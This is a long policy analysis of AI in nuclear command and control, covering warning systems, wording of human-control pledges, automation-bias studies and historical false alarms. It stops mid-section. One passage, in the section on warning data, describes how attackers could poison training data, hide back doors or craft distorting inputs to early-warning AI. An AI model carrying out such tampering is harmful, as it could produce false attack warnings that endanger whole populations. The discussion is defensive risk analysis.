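# What the United States should advocate internationally on AI in nuclear command and control

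## How nuclear command and control works and where AI enters it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers, links and procedures by which a state detects attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits orders. Nuclear-armed states are bringing artificial intelligence into NC3 or into adjacent military systems. US officials promise to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that the system cannot act until a person takes a positive step. Yet in 2025 the United States voted against a United Nations resolution that demanded human control. The position it should take abroad depends on who does what within NC3, how many minutes they have, and which kinds of software they use.

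In the United States, only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons. The rest of the system informs that decision or carries it out. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the governing requirement as "always/never". A presidential order must always get through, whatever the damage, and no weapon must ever go off by accident or without such an order. These two requirements conflict, since almost any measure that makes launch easier also makes a mistaken launch easier. Cortino and Murphy count more than 250 components, from satellites and radars to command aircraft and radio receivers, most of which the armed services added piecemeal from the 1950s on. The Pentagon divides the work into five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces (which includes passing on and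 executing orders) and managing forces.

The system has no clear boundary. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) points out that even a full list of NC3 components would omit a very large number of conventional sensors and networks that feed into it, or could. Software in a system that nobody classifies as nuclear may therefore affect a nuclear decision.

### From detection to execution

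Suppose Russia launches a large number of land-based missiles at the United States. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) works through a similar case. Infrared sensors on satellites in high orbit detect the heat of the rocket motors within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere then track the missiles. US practice requires warning from more than one independent type of sensor, because a fault that affects an infrared detector is unlikely to affect a radar at the same time.

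Officers at the warning centres, the Pentagon's National Military Command Center and Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear forces, compare these reports in a series of scripted conferences over secure lines. They assess the data in the early conferences. If the signs of attack grow stronger, a missile attack conference follows, which adds the President, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

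The President then has to decide how to respond. A military aide who stays nearby carries the briefcase known as the "football", which holds war plans, codes and secure communications equipment. The strike options come from a prepared library or from plans that STRATCOM has adapted to the crisis. To authenticate the order, the President uses codes on a card called the "biscuit". Authentication confirms who is giving the order but does not check whether the warning was true.

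Once the President has decided, the Pentagon command centre turns the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, and sends it simultaneously by satellite, radio, and aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines at very low frequency. Crews compare the message with sealed authenticators they already hold, and two people must each confirm it and act. Most US weapons also carry permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent arming without the right code and were designed to slow the process. Once the order has been confirmed, bombers can still turn back and submarines can wait, but land-based missiles launch quickly and cannot be disabled after they leave the silo.

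Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at as little as 15 to 30 minutes, and at only minutes for missiles launched from submarines or nearby territory. Neither Hays nor Cortino and Murphy break this time down by step, and much of the procedure is secret. If we assume, for illustration, that radar confirmation and assessment take five minutes, and that drafting the order, sending it and launching take another five, a 30-minute warning leaves 20 minutes for the conference, the choice of option and authentication together. A 15-minute warning leaves five. There may be no time for a decision before the first impact if the missile comes from a submarine close to the coast.

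### Launch on warning and strategic stability

The time limit applies only if the President wants to launch on warning, which means retaliating after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. Leaders consider this because missiles in fixed silos are easy targets and may be destroyed if they wait. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin 2025) explains that if the indicators are wrong and no attack is under way, the intended retaliation would start the war.

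Hays describes two alternatives to launch on warning. A President could launch after the first detonations, which he calls launch under attack, or ride out the whole strike and respond with whatever survives. US plans contain elements of all three, and the government deliberately leaves adversaries unsure which it would follow. This makes it hard to give a general verdict on AI in NC3, because software that saves three minutes or produces a false alarm matters a great deal under launch on warning but rather little to a country that intends to ride out an attack. Lin observes that giving up silo-based missiles would reduce the risk from false warnings however computers were used, because nobody would need to launch those missiles in a hurry, but he does not say that the United States should give them up.

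Strategic stability means that no nuclear-armed state gains by striking first or fears that it must. Much of it depends on submarines, which an attacker cannot find and so cannot destroy. AI could weaken it without being used in NC3. If one side combined AI with better sensors and learned to locate the other's submarines or mobile missile launchers, the other side would have reason to doubt that its forces could survive a first strike. Lin and Shanahan both treat this as a serious risk to stability.

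Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, summarises a more hopeful 2018 report from Tsinghua University. The report argued that better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information where states do not trust each other, and that a country can answer the new threats by hardening its silos. But reconnaissance good enough to reassure a government that no missiles are moving is also good enough to help it target those missiles.

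### Three things called AI

Computers have been part of the warning system for about seventy years. In the 1950s, the SAGE air-defence network used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptors. The early-warning radars that followed filtered clutter automatically, and by the 1970s satellites automatically recognized infrared signatures to distinguish missile plumes from the background. All of this is rule-based automation, in which a programmer writes the instructions and an engineer can, at least in principle, trace how an input produced an output. Some writers count it as AI, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) has a chapter on historical uses of AI in NC3.

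In machine learning, engineers show the system many examples instead of writing a rule. The system adjusts a very large set of internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples, then applies those numbers to new data. Such a classifier might take in an object's speed, shape and altitude and return a probability that it is a missile. Lin stresses that the system learns statistical correlations, and that a person who inspected the parameters generally could not work out why it gave a particular answer. This is tolerable in most uses because the operator can compare many outputs with the truth. Machine learning is poorly suited to nuclear warning because there has never been a large nuclear missile attack to learn from, so the examples must come from test launches, other missile firings and simulation.

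Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are a form of machine learning that produces text. They can summarise intelligence reports, draft courses of action or, when built as agents, carry out a series of tasks on their own. Shanahan thinks they are arguably the more immediate risk because they seem the furthest removed from nuclear weapons. An intelligence analyst might use a model to condense some reporting, and the summary could then pass into an assessment and on into nuclear planning with nothing to show that a model wrote it. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any such use in work that supports nuclear options. He also judged the models of September 2025 too brittle, biased and opaque for this work. His criticism of their brittleness is partly out of date because newer models have improved, but they are still opaque. Better summaries also make the disclosure problem worse,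 because readers have less reason to question them.

A policy that fails to separate these technologies will cover too much or too little. A ban on "AI in NC3", read literally, could include radar processing that has run since the Cold War, while a ban on letting AI launch weapons would not cover a language model used in an intelligence office.

### What AI could do, and what states are reported to be doing

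The public evidence is thin. Lin wrote in 2025 that outsiders do not know how any specific nation uses AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command. Shanahan went further and found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3, which is difficult to reconcile with testimony he quotes. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate" human decision-making, and spoke of adopting it into the nuclear systems architecture. Hays says more carefully that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Official intent so far therefore extends to work that supports the decision, but not to the decision itself.

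China's official documents give principles but few details, so Saalman relies heavily on technical journals, media and industry reports. Her survey does not cover Russia. Hays says the United States must anticipate more sophisticated AI in Russian and Chinese NC3, which is a forecast rather than a report of a system in service. Neither Saalman nor Hays documents Russian use of AI in any of the functions described below, but the subject is so secret that this is weak evidence that Russia isn't using it.

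Most analysts expect AI to enter nuclear command and control first through early warning. It could help distinguish real launches from space debris or sunlight on clouds, compare a new infrared signature with those of known missiles, and flag a sensor that has begun to fail. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the current American system as semi-automated: machines detect and track, and people interpret. She also cites the clearest reported case of machine learning in this area, software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms for picking out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. A Chinese government white paper of November 2025 lists strategic early warning and rapid response among the capabilities China is building, but the passage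 Saalman quotes does not mention AI. Saalman does include radars and early-warning platforms among the Chinese systems thought to use AI for situational awareness. She also suggests, as an inference, that AI would help China's Rocket Force sift data from its growing sensor network.

Intelligence fusion means joining many sources into a single picture. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, was inviting bids for a tool to do this with radar, satellite imagery, video and classified reports on space and missile threats. Its solicitation, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, asks for results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and ideally two. It requires visible reasoning, confidence scores and a direct machine-to-machine feed to drive automated command-and-control workflows. Alerts must suit three arrangements: an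 analyst in the loop, a human "on the loop" (the system acts by itself unless a person stops it), or full automation.

The solicitation does not mention NC3. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, presented it as a matter of missile defence, while Agahi treats it as a sign of where nuclear warning may go. Her inference is reasonable because the sensors and the threats overlap. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* makes a bolder inference from contracts and commanders' statements, that AI is entering the systems that predict launches and identify what to disable beforehand, known as "left of launch" operations. If that is right, it threatens stability in the same way that Lin and Shanahan fear submarine tracking would, because the other side would have to worry about losing its missiles before it could use them.

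Planning and decision support bring AI closer to the President. Decision support is software that filters, summarises or recommends for a human who decides. In peacetime it could work out flight paths for cruise missiles, a task Lin thinks suitable because planners have time to check the result. In a crisis it could model how an adversary might respond to a given move, or propose options that nobody in the room had considered. The official American evidence for these uses is Cotton's general statement of intent. Such tools are arriving outside the nuclear field. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one with no stated nuclear role. Saalman lists China's H-6N and H-20 bombers among platforms thought to use AI for decision-making, and notes that Chinese technical journals closely follow American work on generative AI.

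Hays ranks the hazards of AI by task. His highest category includes even crisis advice, when leaders treat it as authoritative under time pressure, alongside a strike that no human has authorised. He puts software that decides which reports reach a commander first in the middle category. That seems right, if anything a little lenient, because the order of the reports strongly influences what the commander believes after four minutes.

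The use of AI in communications and cyber defence gets less attention than it deserves. AI could detect jamming or intrusion and reroute traffic faster than any operator, which serves the "always" half of the always/never rule. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA has been developing autonomous agents to defend critical networks, and the next generation of protected communications satellites is to be designed so that AI can be added later. Neither means that AI is in service on nuclear links. Hays points out that a network that reroutes itself under attack might bypass a key official, which would in effect pass authority to someone else without anyone deciding that it should. Saalman describes AI as enhancing China's command and surveillance networks in general, but does not document a nuclear communications system that uses it.

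There is more evidence of AI use in maintenance, and less to fear from it. Predictive maintenance uses sensor and repair data to replace parts shortly before they fail. A wrong prediction about a valve costs money, and someone can usually catch it in time. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* reported in August 2026 that the Air Force was seeking a single AI interface for some 60 disconnected systems that hold data on the Minuteman III, a land-based missile that may have to serve for decades beyond its planned retirement. Saalman's list of American uses also leans toward maintenance. It includes diagnostics, upkeep of the B-52H bomber, management of the warhead stockpile, and OpenAI models at the national laboratories, though she says only that AI "may have been" integrated in some of these areas.

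There is least to report about AI in launch execution, the function that people picture when they think of nuclear command and control. Lin knows of no serious proposal to entrust the launch decision to a computer. AI could still assist with peripheral tasks, such as spotting anomalies in the authentication of orders. Hays is wary even of that, because the locks and two-person rules work partly by being slow, and engineers tend to tune AI for speed. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a presidential order. Chinese leaders affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in a 2024 statement with the United States. Russia inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating if the leadership had been destroyed, but its design predates modern machine learning,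 so it is weak evidence about Russian AI.

### Why the question is pressing now

NC3 last had a significant upgrade in the 1980s, according to Cortino and Murphy. The Pentagon is now replacing many elements of it (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026), along with the missiles, submarines and bombers that NC3 directs. The Congressional Budget Office put the ten-year cost of operating, sustaining and modernising all US nuclear forces, including NC3, at $946 billion (cited in Congressional Research Service, 2025). At a STRATCOM symposium, its commander, Admiral Richard Correll, spoke of a "once-in-every-other-generation" effort and said the Pentagon is integrating AI at the same time (Exchange Monitor, *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*).

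The two programmes overlap in time and are also technically linked. Many of the old components are analogue and incompatible with machine learning, an obstacle that their digital replacements remove. New constellations of warning satellites will also produce far more data than a few large satellites did, and because its quality will be uneven, analysts will want software to help them handle it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* accordingly predicts that AI will appear first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools.

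Existing warning satellites have been certified through a formal process meant to show that they will perform exactly as intended, even under attack. Hays reports that the armed forces are deploying distributed networks faster than anyone is working out how to certify them, and that these networks may contribute to nuclear warning without certification. He asks how much weight a President should give to their data but does not offer an answer.

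If the last upgrade is any guide, what engineers build in the next few years will stay in service for decades. Requiring that a human assess raw sensor data, or that a machine feed not reach a given network, costs far less to write into a specification than to add afterwards. But modernisation contracts govern only NC3 itself, and Shanahan worries about AI that enters from outside it, on a timetable that no nuclear programme office controls. Still, there is time to set such requirements at low cost, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that experts at a February 2026 roundtable saw significant room for policy to reduce the risks.

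The policy question is what the United States should ask other nuclear-armed states to accept concerning AI in NC3, and what it should be ready to accept itself. Five positions are open to it, and it could hold several at once:

- Unilateral restraint: limit its own use of AI without waiting for others to do the same.
- A declaratory norm: join other nuclear-armed states in a public standard of conduct that has no legal force and no inspection.
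- United Nations texts: back, try to amend or oppose resolutions on human control that are addressed to all states.
- Negotiated limits: agree with rivals on restrictions, binding in law or politically, with stated obligations on each side.
- Risk-reduction measures: pursue hotlines, notifications and safety reviews that lower the chance of error without restricting forces or software.

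## What a promise of human control does and does not cover

Most of these positions need some account of what must be left to people, which governments usually call "human control". Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control in some form, so any U.S. proposal will probably start there. How much the promise is worth depends on which steps of NC3 it covers and what the person at each step can actually do.

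The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" come from the debate over autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* gives the US Defense Department's 2012 definition of the first, which covered weapons whose operator must select and authorise specific targets. A human on the loop can only stop the system. When the human is out of the loop, the machine selects and acts, and nobody can intervene.

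These terms suit a missile battery better than they suit NC3. A battery has a single loop that runs from the radar to the interceptor. A nuclear decision passes through warning centres, a conference, the President, the command centre and the launch crews, and a person could be in charge at one of these points but not at another. If software determines that an attack is under way and a general only relays the result to the President, there is a human in the launch loop, but no one in the warning loop has assessed whether the attack is real.

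The terms also do not indicate what the person is able to do. Effective human control means control by someone who has the time, information and authority to refuse what the machine suggests. Formal control requires only that someone sign off. An officer with ten minutes and full authority has little control if the screen shows a conclusion and none of the data behind it. The same officer would have about as little control with the raw data but only forty seconds. If standing orders require the officer to forward every alert above a certain score, more time or data will not give the officer control.

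### The words of the pledges

The table gives the operative words of the main pledges from 2022 to mid-2026. Most come from the Arms Control Association's collection. The Russian wording comes from *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a commentary on Russia's report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The French entry translates a passage from *Report in the Context of Actions 5, 20 and 21 of the Final Document* (2025), which France submitted ahead of the same conference.

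| Who and when | What people keep | Over what |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control" | "our nuclear weapons", "at all times" |
| United States, Britain and France, joint NPT paper, August 2022 | "human control and involvement" | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" |
| United States, Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | a human "in the loop" | "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President", namely those "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment" |
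| Summit on military AI in South Korea, 2024 (the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan among those endorsing) | "human control and involvement" | the same actions as in the 2022 joint paper |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control" | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| US Congress, section 1638, fiscal 2025 defence authorisation act | "positive human actions", a principle that AI "should not compromise" | "execution of decisions by the President with respect to the employment of nuclear weapons" |
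| France, national report, March 2025 | a decision by the President of the Republic alone | the use of nuclear weapons |
| China, white paper, November 2025 | "ultimate responsibility" and "human control" | "all relevant weapons systems" |
| India, foreign secretary's statement, February 2026 | "human control" | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| Russia, national report, spring 2026 | "decisive human involvement and judgment" | "the field of nuclear weapons", with "strict control" by the highest leadership |
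| United States, national report, May 2026 | a human "in the loop", "in all cases" | "informing and executing the President's decisions to initiate or terminate nuclear weapons employment" |
| Pakistan, comment on UN resolution 79/239 | "meaningful human control" | "nuclear weapons employment decisions" |

Some of these statements are weaker than they look. Pakistan's comment supports a principle that other states have committed to and urges the nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. It does not commit Pakistan itself, although Pakistan also endorsed the 2024 summit text. The Chinese sentence does not mention nuclear weapons. The French passage specifies who may decide but does not mention machines, though the Arms Control Association notes that France's national report for the 2026 conference also recalls the 2022 joint paper. The association's list has no pledge from Israel or North Korea.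 Russia's pledge appears to be new. *Messages from Moscow* says its writer knew of no earlier Russian statement of the kind, and welcomes the report's description of human involvement as an "absolute constant" amid technological progress.

The biggest difference is in the right-hand column. Biden and Xi affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", the last step in a long process. Both governments would keep their word even if software filtered the warning data, ranked the reports, drafted the options and recommended one of them, as long as a leader made the choice. The three Western governments had gone much further in 2022, covering both "informing" and "executing" a decision. Informing includes warning, intelligence and advice, and executing includes authentication, transmission and the launch crews. The clause on human action in section 1638 covers only execution,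 not the advice that reaches the President.

The terms in the middle column also matter because they differ in strength. A person who has control can direct what happens, whereas a human in the loop need only take a step that the process requires. "Ultimate responsibility" is weaker still, because a commander can bear responsibility for something that a machine did unprompted. China's white paper uses that phrase but also calls for human control in the same sentence.

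Shanahan points out that the 2022 joint paper does not mention AI. If anything, this makes its promise broader, because it covers rule-based automation as well as machine learning, and no government can escape it by arguing that a particular program isn't really AI. The drawback is that, like a ban on "AI in NC3", it also covers the automatic radar processing that no human could do by hand. The three governments presumably consider it sufficient "involvement" for an officer to read the radar's output, but they have not publicly explained the word.

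### Whether the American wording has narrowed

The May 2026 report is the best guide to current American policy, because the 2022 review came from the previous administration and will not be replaced. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he did not plan a formal review and thought the declaratory policy of the first Trump term was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*.

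The new sentence drops "all actions critical to" and adds "in all cases", which on one reading makes the promise broader. Under the old wording, officials could decide which actions were critical. They might have said that a language model summarizing reports in a distant intelligence office was not critical, but it would be harder to deny that the model helps to inform the President. "In all cases" also seems to rule out exceptions, such as one for an attack that kills the leadership.

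The words "all actions" required a human at every critical step. Without them, the sentence can be read more narrowly, so that one person somewhere in the process of informing the President would satisfy it. "In all cases" would then mean that every decision has a human in its loop, while some of the actions leading up to it may have none.

On balance, the 2026 wording is at least as broad as the 2022 wording but less strict about human control at each step. The drafters may simply have shortened the text, and the Arms Control Association treats the report as a reaffirmation of existing policy. An American official could settle the matter in one sentence by confirming that a person remains involved in every critical action. Until someone does, other governments can interpret the omission as it suits them.

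### How people treat a machine's advice

Formal control works only if people reject bad advice from a machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, partly blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

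The researchers tested for the tendency in 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. The samples were representative except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by features such as the shape of the tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then classified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden. After most answers, they received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

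Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those in the middle range, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it and that more knowledge corrects this. People who had failed every practice round changed their answers on the AI's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

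These figures measure reliance, not bias, because a person who switches to a correct answer has used the machine well. Few participants were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both questions on AI knowledge correctly, so the 16% depends heavily on the statistical model.

Later work by Horowitz and Kahn gives a reason to expect fairly junior personnel to perform differently from the public. They had seen no such reason when they defended using ordinary adults in their earlier survey, arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

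In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages are out of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for skill, age, sex and attitudes to AI, Kahn and colleagues found rates of 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets switched more often when told that the AI was well tested (8.5%) than when told that testing was still going on (4.6%), while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Yet both groups refused correct advice about equally often, the cadets in 44.4% of trials and the civilians in 45.1%.

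So lay samples probably exaggerate how readily trained officers accept bad advice, perhaps by a factor of two on this task. But the comparison has weaknesses. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were students who volunteered for a little course credit, and fewer than half of those invited took part. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education explains the difference, but say they cannot prove it.

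A classroom exercise differs from a missile attack conference much more than civilians differ from cadets. Nobody in either study had to believe that millions of lives depended on the answer. The design also left out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alarm. For a warning officer, these matter as much as accepting a false alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. People are therefore likely to stop checking a warning system that has been right every day for ten years.

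For the President, though, the lay sample may be the better guide, because the President is an elected civilian who may have had no training in the limits of these systems. Evidence that officers resist bad advice is reassuring about the warning centre, but we can infer little from it about how the President would respond.

Training is only part of the answer. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs make people verify the machine's output independently, and that simplistic or mentally taxing explanations can increase misplaced trust. This is a reason for caution about tools like the threat-fusion system the Defense Innovation Unit wants, which would show its reasoning and confidence scores. Those features help an analyst who has time to check what they are based on, but they may only make the output more persuasive to an analyst in a hurry. Kahn and colleagues add that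 the operator may not be at fault. If procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, an officer who follows them is not showing bias but still has only formal control.

### Five cases

An early-warning system might use machine learning to report an attack, with an officer passing the report on. The Biden-Xi wording does not cover this case, because the leader still decides. The American pledges of 2022 and 2026 do cover it, since the alert informs the decision, but the officer's presence formally satisfies them. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) describe how an AI could generate data showing a threat that does not exist. Backup systems may correct the data, or operators may check it against the source. If both safeguards fail, the false data moves up the chain of command, and others use it to draft strike recommendations.

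Some invented numbers illustrate how much the officer's check can matter. Suppose that backup systems miss one false alert in 100. If the officer examines the data and wrongly accepts one false alert in 12, about the cadets' rate with wrong advice, then one in 1,200 gets through. If the officer merely relays what the screen shows, one in 100 gets through, even though a human is still in the loop. The one-in-1,200 figure holds only if the safeguards fail independently, which they will not if the backup systems and the officer's display depend on the same model.

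A language model that drafts the President's options is harder to judge. The 2024 wording again does not restrict this use, but the word "informing" covers it. A staff officer might approve the draft, and the President would choose freely from its three options without learning that the model had discarded a fourth. The President would still have a real choice, but the model's selection would already have determined much of the decision. Effective control would require that planners had worked out their own options, or at least seen what the model left out, and that the President knew a model had been used. Shanahan warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence behind a recommendation, so this disclosure has to be routine.

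Automated retaliation is another gap. A leader who fears a strike on the capital might switch on a system that will launch if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the government. The leader could say, with some justification, that a human decided in advance to use nuclear weapons. The Biden-Xi wording does not clearly exclude this, and neither does China's "ultimate responsibility" or Russia's "strict control" by its highest leaders. The American wording is stronger because it calls for a positive human action in execution. If the machine sends the order straight to the missiles, no person takes that action, which conflicts with section 1638 and with the pledges of 2022 and 2026.

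But the system might instead release launch authority to a crew in a bunker, who then turn the keys themselves. Because humans would execute the launch, this arrangement would not violate the clause in section 1638, even though software alone had judged that an attack had taken place. The pledges that cover "informing" would still apply. To exclude every version, a government would have to promise more specifically that national leaders will make a fresh decision after the attack.

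Some software could block a launch but not start one. It might, for example, halt an order when it finds something odd in the authentication. Such software could not be used to start a war, and it serves the "never" half of the always/never rule. But it conflicts with several of the pledges if they are taken literally, because it acts by itself and stands between the President's decision and its execution. If no one can override it, the President has lost control of the weapons, and an enemy who learned to trigger the block could leave the country unable to launch for an hour.

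Still, it would be odd for a safety pledge to forbid a safety device, when the electronic locks on most American weapons already work in much this way. People also sometimes overrule a machine that is right. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down. The sensible rule is that a machine should never be able to start a launch but may hold one up if a named person can lift the hold within a known time. None of the pledges in the table makes this distinction.

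Almost no promise of human control covers a conventional AI system that strikes an enemy's NC3. Even the broad wording of 2022 does not apply, because the attacker uses no nuclear weapon and makes no nuclear decision. Yet such a strike may be more likely to lead to nuclear use than a badly designed options memo, because the victim may see it as the start of an attempt to disarm it. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which had AI-based guidance and target recognition, and hit the Nur Khan air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that there had been 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

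AI handled guidance and recognition in that strike, and a cruise missile without it would have alarmed Pakistan just as much. But the episode shows how one state's conventional weapon can take away another state's effective control, since Pakistani officers were fully in the loop and had less than a minute to act. Only broader statements on military AI cover such cases. Examples include China's reference to "all relevant weapons systems" and Russia's acceptance, in December 2024, of human control over AI-equipped weapons as "an important constraint". Even these statements cover only who controls a weapon, not where it may be aimed.

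### The argument about definitions

Russia accepted that constraint in a comment on a UN resolution about military AI. In the same document, it opposed using common terms such as "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and "explainability" in international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them.

Russia is right that terms such as "human control" lack agreed definitions. Su and colleagues find that countries understand human control differently, for example as a human in the loop or a human on the loop, and that states have yet to specify which actions must stay under human oversight. The terms can still be useful, because states can define them in the agreement that uses them, as they often do. Russia's own report of 2026 relies on "decisive human involvement and judgment", which is no better defined than the phrases it rejects.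 Russia's objection is rather weak against a political declaration and strongest against a binding treaty, under which one party could accuse another of breaking a rule the two had understood differently.

Saltini and Pan call the present pledges little more than an illusion of safety, because this same vagueness lets almost any arrangement satisfy them. They propose that states instead agree on a result, such as keeping the risk of an accidental launch below one in ten million per year, and that each state decide how to achieve it. Their model is nuclear power regulation, where by 1986 the American regulator had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation.

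The proposal is attractive because it covers any technology and gives no credit for a human who merely signs off. But reactor engineers can test pumps and valves, and they have decades of operating records. No one has comparable records of officers facing a false attack warning, and Saltini and Pan concede that their methods handle human and organisational failings poorly. They also accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but think trying would still be worthwhile because it would expose how little the pledges guarantee. That seems right for an exercise inside each government. But if an international standard set a figure that nobody can measure, states could claim to meet it as easily as they can claim "human control".

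A more modest remedy is to keep the phrase and spell out what it requires. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues for turning the broad principle into "operational safeguards". For warning, a safeguard might be to show an officer sensor data that no model has filtered. For advice, it might be to disclose any model that helped write the options.

One argument for vague wording is that it has allowed seven governments with very different systems to go on record. Another is that detailed wording could expose secrets, though this argument is stronger for some details than for others. An adversary would learn very little from a promise that two officers will examine the raw data, but a promise that they will have at least six minutes to do it would reveal how fast an attack would have to be.

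## Whether AI makes nuclear war by mistake more likely

Loose promises of human control would matter less if AI added nothing to the danger. The argument that it does, and that other countries' use of AI is therefore Washington's business, has four premises:

1. AI will make errors that are hard to foresee, because there is almost no real data on nuclear attack.
2. Human checks will not catch enough of those errors.
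3. The errors that slip through make nuclear use more likely.
4. One state's errors endanger the others, so its use of AI is not a domestic matter alone.

The conclusion needs all four, and they are not equally secure.

### What a warning system has to learn from

Warning centres have no data from a large nuclear missile attack, but they have recorded many events that briefly resembled one. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), counted 3,703 routine "missile display conferences", the lowest level of consultation among command posts, between January 1979 and June 1980. Each followed either a physical event that a sensor had picked up or a change to the sensors. Duty officers held another 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. A classifier could learn a lot from these records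 about natural phenomena that resemble the heat of a rocket.

The four alarms that reached the next level, the threat assessment conference, had odder causes. This conference brings in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In one case, a radar mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile. In another, simulated data got into the live computer of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian command that assesses such warnings. The third alarm came from a Soviet training launch with an unusual predicted track, and the fourth from a faulty chip. An engineer assembling training examples in 1978 might have thought of the rocket body and the Soviet launch, but probably not the simulated data or the chip.

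Testing cannot fill the gap. Suppose a contractor promises a system that raises a false alarm only once in 10,000 days. To confirm this with 95% confidence, the military would have to run the system in service for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a single false alarm. Engineers can replay recorded data much faster, but a replay tests the system only against sources of false alarms that are already on record.

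An attacker may also cause the error deliberately. The Federation of American Scientists warns that attackers could poison training data, hide back doors in code or craft inputs that distort early-warning analysis, and that such tampering could spread unnoticed because large models are opaque. Attackers look for the inputs on which a system does worst, so its error rate in normal operation is a poor guide to how often it would fail under attack.

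Conventional equipment also fails unexpectedly, but investigators traced the 1980 alarms to one integrated circuit, and NORAD changed its design in response. Such a repair would be much harder with a large model because its workings are opaque. The claim that AI will make unforeseeable errors is therefore weak for everyday nuisances but strong for rare faults and deliberate interference, which are the cases most likely to reach a President.

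### Four alarms and what stopped them

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* blames a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The GAO, Congress's audit office, refers to test data accidentally entering the operational system. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the warning woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, who was about to telephone President Carter when he learned that it was false. A check of the sensors themselves stopped the alarm. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that neither the radars nor the satellites showed any sign of an attack. People were also sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

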